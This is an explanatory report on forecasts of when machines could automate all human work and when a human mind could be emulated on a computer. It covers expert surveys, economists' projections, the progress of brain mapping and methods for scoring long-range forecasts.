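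Answers to another 2023 question make the FAOL date look too late. A separate group of 282 researchers gave a median estimate of a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that estimate would make it likely that machines could do every job by 2077, 39 years before the combined date for FAOL.

The surveys give no single date for the automation of all work, because the date shifts by most of a lifetime depending on which of two wordings the question uses. Only one wording puts it in the early 22nd century. Adamczewski found that journalists and other writers have mostly reported the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledged that its own headline figure, then 2059, was biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

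### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organizers asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for each event to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the others how likely each event was within a fixed number of years. Both ways of asking should lead to the same forecast, but the second group's answers implied much later dates. For HLMI, the combined answers reached 50% after 17 years when researchers chose the year, and after 34 when they chose the probability.

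The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same effect. These are medians from 2023.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

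The typical researcher who chose a year expected even odds of high-level machine intelligence in 2043, while the typical researcher who chose a probability expected them in 2063. For full automation of labor, researchers who chose a probability gave a median chance of 10% within fifty years. Those who chose a year gave medians of forty years for a 10% chance and seventy years for even odds. One possible reason for the gap is that people take the years in a question as a hint about the likely range. A researcher asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years may feel that certainty should come well after 50 years.

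Researchers also disagreed widely about when full automation of labor (FAOL) would become as likely as not. Their estimates were 20 years or less for 15% of them, and 200 years or more for another 15%. The median timelines have shortened since the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey's medians as 50 years for a 10% chance of FAOL, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

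### How the method of averaging moves the date

Grace and colleagues combined these answers into one curve by averaging the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to 784,000 years.

When opinions are far apart, averaging keeps the curve away from both 0% and 100%, because confident people on each side pull it towards the middle. Suppose three researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2100 at 2%, 10% and 96%. The average is 36%, but the median is 10%. For a much later year they might answer 5%, 95% and 99%, which gives an average of 66% and a median of 95%.

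The FAOL answers look very much like this example. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of researchers close to 0% and another close to 100%, with fewer in between. He combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, because both concern human-level performance, and took the median instead of the mean. The table compares his result with that of the published method. Using the published method, he calculated a 50% date for FAOL of 2110 instead of 2116.

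| Answers and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Full automation becomes 80% likely only in the 29th century under the published method, but by 2103 under Adamczewski's. The same people's answers can therefore support either an even chance of full automation by the early 22nd century or a chance of more than 80%.

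Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he adopted it mainly for convenience. He is more confident that readers should see how much the experts disagree. In his analysis, the middle half of them put the chance of automation at 1% to 60% by 2048 and at 25% to 100% by 2103.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports both groups' answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence.

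The institute defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour. This is easier to achieve than HLMI because it excludes physical work, allows failure on up to a tenth of the tasks and permits a higher price, but harder because the system has to outperform an excellent worker.

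The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave an even chance that it would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The same calculation with the experts' other dates gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would pass 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047, so their overall chance reaches about 40% three years earlier.

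These figures are rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median of each respondent's own product. The difference between 40% and 50% still matters, because a reader who hears that experts expect AGI by 2050 may think they consider it at least as likely as not, when their answers suggest they consider it less likely than not.

The question was also about what the panel will say, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. Panel members might take years to agree that a system meets the definition, or never agree. The institute had a similar problem in an earlier round, when it asked experts what share of the panel would choose a certain description of AI in 2030 and presented the average answer, 23%, as a probability. It reworded the result after a critic objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

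Some evidence suggests that the experts underestimate short-term progress. When the survey began on 20 April, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model. This is one measure in one occupation, so it is weak evidence about whether 2050 is too late a forecast for all occupations.

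A survey with a narrower definition and different respondents gives a much earlier date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. It also calls this HLMI, but the surveys of AI researchers use that name for all tasks, including physical ones. Its respondents chose to take part in a survey run by a group known for predicting very rapid progress.

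The institute's panel also compared AI's effects by 2040 with those of past inventions. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave an 8.5% chance of the second outcome, which comes closest to a technological singularity.

### What economists expect

Economists have mostly asked what happens once machines can do all human work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected long-range forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The study, which also appeared as NBER working paper 35046, took participants eight hours on average, which explains why only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, even at $100 an hour.

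Everybody considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do now. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do nearly all five-day programming jobs, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

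The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Growth of the economy, late 2020s | Growth, late 2040s | Participation rate, 2030 | Participation rate, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

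Even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. That share was 62.6% in January 2025, and part of the expected fall would happen anyway as the population ages. By comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute about 4 percentage points of the fall to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs.

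Growth of 3.5% a year would double the economy in 20 years, but it is far below the 20% that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity. The AI specialists expected more, with a median of 5.3% in the rapid scenario, and some gave figures well above 10%.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that earlier inventions took decades to spread. This is a reasonable guide to the slow and moderate scenarios, but nobody can check whether it holds in the rapid one, because no economy has ever had machines that surpassed people at most tasks. The economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled their answers for it, the result was roughly a one in seven chance that the labor force participation rate would be below 45% in 2050, which would be lower than any in modern American history.

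Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement stems less from their views on how fast AI will improve than from their views on what very capable AI would do to the economy. Better forecasts of HLMI would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement. The economists' answers also do not cover FAOL, because people still do some tasks better than AI even in the rapid scenario.

### What machines could do by 2026

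The most detailed evidence on ordinary work comes from office tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers judged the results in over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the systems succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by summer 2025.

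Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI takes over work in sudden jumps, a few kinds of task at a time, or improves steadily at most kinds at once. They found mainly steady improvement. If it continues, the leading systems will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. This would give most office workers some warning, although six years is short compared with a career.

A success rate of 70% is far from enough to replace a person. If a day's work consists of ten such tasks and the failures are independent, AI would complete a whole day without a failure about 3% of the time. With a success rate of 88% it would do so on 28% of days, and with 97% on 74%. People make mistakes too, so a machine need not be perfect, but the standard in the study was only "minimally sufficient quality", and many employers want better.

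The tasks also leave out all work done by hand or in person. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave 33 of 39 milestones a better-than-even chance of being reached within ten years. The six exceptions included installing the wiring in a new house, which no robot is close to doing alone, and proving publishable mathematical theorems. The researchers may have been too cautious about theorems, since OpenAI's unreleased model is already producing proofs that a computer can check.

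Driverless taxis are the most visible machines doing a whole physical job. They already carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in selected areas. In Karger and colleagues' moderate scenario for 2030, they can drive anywhere a person can. Homes and building sites are harder for robots than roads, because each one is different and a robot has to handle objects without breaking them.

Machines in 2026 can therefore do a large and growing part of the mental work done on computers, and a small part of all other work. This fits an early date for the institute's AGI better than an early date for HLMI or FAOL, which also require machines that can replace plumbers and nurses.

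### From ability to use

Employers use AI for much less than it can do. By mid-2025, it completed most of the text-based tasks in Mertens and colleagues' tests, but only 5.7% of working hours involved generative AI. That figure includes people who used it to help with their own work, so employers must have handed over an even smaller share of work completely.

AI is used most in software development, but productivity there has not risen as much as the amount of code produced. Anthropic, for example, has not found a sustained doubling of its pace even though AI writes most of its code. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and deal with whatever breaks.

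### From use to unemployment

AI's effect on employment is small so far and hard to separate from other causes. Karger and colleagues review the early studies. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but still saw no widespread displacement.

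A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers. But the fall was no greater in firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it, such as weaker demand or companies cutting back after overhiring. Other American studies found that wages in the most exposed industries had not fallen and that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. Together, the studies make it plausible that AI is already eliminating some entry-level jobs, but they don't support the idea that people in general are running out of work.

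Some company leaders expect this to change quickly. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. That is much more drastic than the economists' median forecast, and people can check it by 2030.

Full automation would not necessarily end employment either. Simon's argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing what they are least bad at. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can write 5 reports or clean 5 rooms. In the time each takes to clean one room, the machine could write 10 reports and the person only one. An employer with few machines will therefore have them write reports and pay the person to clean, even though the machine is better at both.

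The argument that people would keep their jobs holds only while machines are scarce, and it doesn't imply that wages would hold up. If anyone can rent another machine for $10 an hour and it cleans ten rooms in that time, each room costs $1, and a person who cleans five rooms an hour can't earn more than $5. FAOL by definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so the same limit would apply in every occupation. People could keep their jobs only by accepting less than a machine costs for the same work, and in many cases less than they could live on.

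Some paid work would remain because customers want a human being to do it. Audiences still follow human chess champions, for example, although programs play better. The survey questions leave out the advantage of being human, which could be worth a lot. Nobody knows how many people could earn a living this way.

Whether the rest stopped working would depend largely on whether they had another income. Governments could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone a basic income, or guarantee people jobs that machines could do more cheaply. Of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, 37% supported a universal basic income, 14% a job guarantee and 72% retraining for workers. Retraining helps people whose occupation has disappeared, but it would achieve little if machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

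## How soon a human mind could be copied to a computer

Mind uploading needs its own forecast because machines could take over every job without anyone copying a human brain. Uploading would require preserving the brain, scanning it, modeling it on a computer, and giving the copy a real or virtual body. Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain, so anything the scan missed could not be recovered later.

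The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on most of these steps and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### How much detail a copy needs

Nobody knows how finely a model must represent the brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a few large functional parts down to quantum effects, and estimated the computing power needed for most of them. The table shows six of these levels, with the earliest year in which they thought $1 million would buy a supercomputer fast enough for each.

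| What the model represents | Calculations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 |
| Single neurons and the pulses they fire | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical currents in the parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Chemicals in the parts of each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

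Most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop thought that copying a human mind would require simulating the brain at a level of detail somewhere between single neurons and the chemicals inside them. The computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million across that range, which amounts to about 46 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years.

The dates in the table have turned out too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer known to reach 10^18 calculations per second, did so in 2022, three years late, and cost about $600 million.

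### Preserving the brain

A brain starts to decay soon after its blood supply stops. The most promising way to prevent this is to pump in aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place, followed by a kind of antifreeze. Technicians can then cool the brain until it turns glassy without forming ice crystals, which would tear its cells.

*Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reports that chemical preservation has kept the connectome intact in other mammals. Nobody has published a procedure that reliably does this for a whole human brain. After the heart stops, small blood vessels can become blocked, so the chemicals may not reach every part of the brain.

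In some operations surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that stable structures store this information. They think short-term memories are more likely to depend on ongoing activity, so a copy would probably lack the person's last moments. Several of these researchers work for organizations that promote or offer preservation, but the evidence from surgery does not depend on their judgement.

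### Scanning it

To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals, is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

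According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. The imaging would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the software's mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so at the same rates the imaging alone would cost $480–720 billion and require 24,000 microscopes running for ten years.

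Expansion microscopy, a newer method, could make this much cheaper. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can distinguish its synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post whose author worked with an AI system, estimates that 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain this way in a year, for perhaps $4 billion in total. This rough estimate assumes that engineers can combine today's best tissue preparation with much faster optics, which nobody has yet done at this resolution.

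The images would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the brain's size and how much data each image point takes up. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.

Mapping neurons costs far less than it used to. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of mapping one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion to map. To map them all for $10 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to 12 cents per neuron. Human neurons are also much larger and more complicated than those of a young fish.

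All this makes scanning enormously expensive, but no known physical law rules it out. A more basic problem is that electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. They can't distinguish most of the receptor molecules that determine how a neuron responds to a signal. Expansion microscopy can label such molecules, but so far only about 20 kinds in the same piece of tissue.

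### Turning the images into a working model

A wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how a neuron will respond. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording activity in a living brain, but they have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice they can record about a million of the 70 million neurons, all near the surface because brain tissue scatters light. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to infer most of its activity from its structure, using rules learned from smaller animals.

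The worm shows why this is difficult. Researchers activated its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because worms also send chemical signals outside their synapses. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much this matters to an emulation.

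A model can closely match recorded activity and still be wrong, because different settings for neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity. A model with the wrong settings can then fail in a new situation.

The greatest difficulty may be learning. Living synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over periods from seconds to weeks, but most brain models keep their connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that a copy with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. If its learning rules were slightly wrong, a copy might change as people do after long-term drug use, becoming a recognizable but different personality.

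Researchers cannot easily find out the right rules, because imaging every synapse with a microscope destroys the tissue. They cannot image the same brain again a week later to see what has changed.

### Running the model and giving it a body

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle if a fairly simple model of each neuron is good enough. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 calculations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That speed is 500 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, a difference of about nine doublings.

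An H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 1 to 3 petabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. The largest AI data centres already have more chips than that. Moving data between the chips quickly enough is harder than getting enough of them. Scientists have simulated networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, but with simplified neurons and without the wiring of a real person's brain, which nobody has mapped.

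A copied brain would also need a body, either a robot or a figure in a virtual world. The body would have to supply something like sight, sound and touch, and move in response to the brain's signals to the muscles. The copy would also have to include the effects of hormones, because they change how the brain responds. If it left out hunger, for example, the copied brain would never want to eat.

### Worms, flies and mice

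The roundworm *C. elegans* is the natural test case because it has 302 neurons and researchers published its wiring map in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has emulated it. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes 136 of the neurons and a virtual body with 96 muscles. It wriggles towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag, but unlike living worms, it can't learn. Its designers adjusted the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings.

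Other researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 worms. The predictions hold for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimate that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to extend this to roughly two minutes.

Work on the fruit fly has gone faster. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value everywhere. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, for example, activated the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts. Of 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, 91% were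 correct.

This is good evidence that wiring alone explains much of some simple behaviour. But the predictions mainly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model's neurons do not fire until someone stimulates them. The model covers about 127,400 neurons, or 91% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues accept 90% as a whole brain in their full report but require 95% in the web edition, so this counts as a whole-brain model only by the full report's threshold.

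Mapping of the mouse brain is much further behind. The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the advanced microscopes that one of these projects is using.

The best-known model of rodent brain tissue, from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, simulates 4.2 million neurons in part of a rat's cortex. Its builders had no complete wiring map, so they used statistical rules to decide which neurons to connect. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a possible rat brain, not the brain of any actual rat. An upload would need to copy the actual connections in one person's brain, since that person's memories probably depend on connections that other people do not have.

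*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that researchers could faithfully emulate brains of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, potentially within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The worm *C. elegans* is a reason for caution. Its brain is hundreds of times smaller than a fly's, and researchers have had its wiring data since 1986, but they have not yet faithfully emulated it.

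### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal of the claim.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Taste and touch activate the matching sensory neurons, and a few of the brain's output neurons make the body turn, walk, groom or feed.

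Separate programs, not the brain model, control the virtual fly's legs. Trained to imitate real flies, they turn a simple command such as "walk faster" into movements of each joint. The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity affects turning or speed, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The virtual fly's vision has little influence on what it does, and the simulation largely leaves out hunger, hormones and learning.

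The Verge reports that Andregg nevertheless called the result "a real uploaded animal" and cited "91% behavior accuracy". Its reporter, who had studied animal behaviour, could not work out what the percentage meant. Shiu's team had reported the same figure in 2024 for the brain model without a body. If Andregg was citing that figure, it measures the accuracy of predictions about neurons and reflexes, not how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

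Shiu worked on the virtual fly, co-wrote the 2025 report and holds shares in Eon. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed standards on what counts as success. Without them, a company could announce the first uploaded mouse or human long before an emulation existed.

### Extending the record of brain maps

The growth of brain maps gives a rough way to estimate a date. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 139,000 in 2024, doubling almost nine times, or once every 4.3 years. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, which would take another 19.2 doublings. At the same pace, the first complete map of a human brain would arrive in about 2107.

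This trend is a line through only two points, so the fit is not evidence that progress follows a line. The table shows how the trend changes with other points. In early 2023, the largest complete brain map was of a fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons. The last two rows show the trend if researchers finish mapping a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, in 2035.

| Maps used | Doubling time | Human brain mapped |
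|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) and fly larva (2023) | 11.1 years | 2299 |
| Worm (1986) and adult fly (2024) | 4.3 years | 2107 |
| Worm (1986) and mouse (2035) | 2.7 years | 2063 |
| Adult fly (2024) and mouse (2035) | 1.2 years | 2048 |

A single new map brought the projected date forward by almost two centuries between 2023 and 2024, and a mouse map in 2035 would bring it forward by another 44 years. The worm-to-mouse trend would give 2055 if the mouse map came in 2030, and about 2070 if it came in 2039. On the 4.3-year trend, however, a whole mouse map would not be expected until the early 2060s. The extrapolation therefore can't support a particular decade for humans, and is mainly useful for identifying the next result to watch.

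Emulating a brain takes more than mapping its connectome. The worm's map is 40 years old, and no one has emulated a worm yet. If the same delay followed a human map in 2107, the first human emulation would come after 2147. The delay could be much shorter, because neuroscientists in 1986 lacked most of the tools they now use to record and control neurons. Shiu's team also published a useful fly model in the same year as the full fly map.

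### What neuroscientists expect

The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues is the best evidence on what specialists think, though its sample is weak. The team invited people who had published research on how brains store memories and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second responded, and 230 of the 312 participants finished the survey.

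The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people did not sign up out of an interest in uploading. The researchers behind the survey, however, had an interest in the subject. Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research into preserving people after death. All three researchers had argued in the 2024 paper on brain preservation that such research deserves serious effort.

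The table gives the median estimate, at each level of confidence, of the year by which at least one member of the species will have been emulated.

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median human date of 2125 is imprecise because participants had to choose the closest year from a list. The list went up in tens from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so 2125 could stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137. The 90% date is even less precise because 2200 was the last year on the list.

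Participants also estimated the probability that a preserved brain contains enough information to create an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave, and 62% if they had recorded from the same brain's cells before preserving it.

These answers fit poorly with the dates. Someone who sees only a 62% chance that the method could work, even with the extra recordings, should not be 90% sure of a human emulation by 2200 unless a different method might succeed. Many participants may have given dates on the assumption that emulation is possible. If so, the chance by 2125 is half of 62%, or 31%, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2180. This is only a rough check, because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that 2125 may be too early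 a date for even odds.

Participants gave a median probability of 41% that anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, but there was no typical opinion, as answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among specialists in memory and 50% among the conference group, though the difference could be due to chance.

About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. But a majority said a scan would have to measure the types and locations of individual molecules in at least some places. On that view, the wiring maps researchers have made so far would not be enough to recover a memory.

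### Dates from people who expect uploading

Proponents usually give earlier dates. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for successful uploading. He expected microscopic robots to travel through the blood vessels and scan the living brain from inside. No such robots exist, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether even a superintelligence could get petabytes of data out of a living brain without damaging it. Microscopes can image living tissue only to a depth of about a millimetre, and hospital brain scanners are thousands of times too coarse.

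The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011. Under its timetable, people would control a robotic body with their thoughts by 2020, a human brain would live on in an artificial body by 2025, an artificial brain would receive a person's personality by 2035, and people would have hologram-like bodies by 2045. Paralysed patients have controlled robotic arms through brain implants, but nobody has moved a living human brain into a machine, so the project is behind on its second stage.

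Hanson, who described an economy of emulated workers in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), is more cautious. He suggested that emulations could arrive within about a century, close to the neuroscientists' median. The Allen Institute, an American research institute that helped map the mouse cortex, published the article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which says human emulation is likely a few decades away.

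Experts have been too optimistic before. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, said in 2009 that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. The European Union then funded his much larger Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without producing such a model.

### Whether the copy would be the same person

The forecasts mean different things depending on what counts as success. In the neuroscientists' survey, the machine had to behave exactly like the original. A machine could do that without being conscious, and without the person who died having survived in any sense.

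Imitating someone is easier than emulating them. A language model trained on a person's diary could copy their style and opinions. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that if a friend asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentioned, the model would probably invent one. An emulation would either remember the holiday or realise it had forgotten. People may soon talk to convincing imitations of dead relatives, but this would not fulfil a forecast of mind uploading.

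Chalmers has argued from a thought experiment that an accurate emulation of a conscious brain would also be conscious. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers finds it implausible that consciousness would vanish with one particular neuron, or fade while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid experiences. The philosopher John Searle replied to claims of this kind that a simulated brain need not think or feel, just as a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. No experiment can yet settle the matter, because an accurate emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

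Whether a person would survive being copied is a separate question. McKenzie and colleagues hold that a person continues to exist as long as the psychological properties that make up their identity continue, and describe this as the predominant view among philosophers. On that view, an accurate copy could be the same person. But a computer could run two copies at once, and two people who go on to live different lives can't both be identical to the original. If scanning ever left the brain unharmed, the original person would also still be there and would gain no extra years from the copy.

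In a large 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, 54% of respondents thought or leaned towards thinking that a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and 27% that the person survives. Even a perfect emulation in 2125 might therefore fail someone who hopes to escape death, though it would still give an employer the person's skills.

### What faster research by AI would change

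AI is already reducing the cost of brain maps. The Wellcome Trust estimates that more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain would come from people correcting the software's mistakes. The newest AI methods make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier ones. If they no longer needed human help, a mouse map would cost a few hundred million dollars, which several governments or a single rich donor could afford. A mouse map in the 2030s would then be plausible even if research in general didn't speed up.

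An AI that could do all research better than people would make a much larger difference. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines which steps would remain slow. Laboratories would still have to grow neurons for experiments, which takes months. They would also need to test the whole process on at least one mouse before trying it on a human brain, and preparing the tissue takes weeks however many robots do the work. The post gives a minimum of about six months, assuming around $10 billion of equipment and that everything works the first time, and a more realistic estimate of over a year.

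If that is roughly right, the date of uploading depends mostly on when such an AI is built. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Allowing ten years for scanning and testing, a human emulation would arrive in the early 2050s, more than seventy years before the neuroscientists' median. But this assumes that the AI, or whoever controls it, will spend the money on uploading, which nobody can predict.

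The estimate also assumes that a clever enough researcher could finish the science quickly, but some experiments can't be sped up. To learn whether an emulated mouse changes over three months as a living mouse does, researchers have to watch a living mouse for three months. The same comparison for a human would take years, and researchers could not use the person they had copied, because the scan would have destroyed that person's brain.

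## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Researchers have graded several hundred older technology forecasts whose target dates have passed, most of them made 10 to 50 years in advance. Hardly any adult alive today will live to find out whether machines can do every job by 2116, or whether anyone has emulated a human brain by 2125.

### How to score a forecast

An examiner scores a forecast by comparing its stated probability with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The most common measure is the Brier score, the average of the squared differences between probability and outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The table shows the calculation for three invented forecasts.

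| Event | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city gets driverless taxis | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A company sells a robot that folds laundry | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A laboratory maps a whole mouse brain | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, so the Brier score is about 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the taxis had not arrived, the first squared gap would have been 0.81 and the score 0.40.

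Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is only part of a good score. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone pick a dry day. This forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect. A better forecaster gives high probabilities on rainy days and low ones on dry days.

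A forecaster's score also depends on how difficult the questions are. If only 10% of the events on a list happen, a person who says "10%" every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. A score of 0.14 would be poor on that list, though it might be very good on another.

Nobody can score a prediction without a date, because it could always still come true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) shows that vague wording causes similar trouble, using examples from old forecasting studies. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, slightly above the true figure of about 370. A 1964 forecast for the same year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no computer could hold an ordinary conversation, so someone scoring the forecast could mark it either right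 or wrong.

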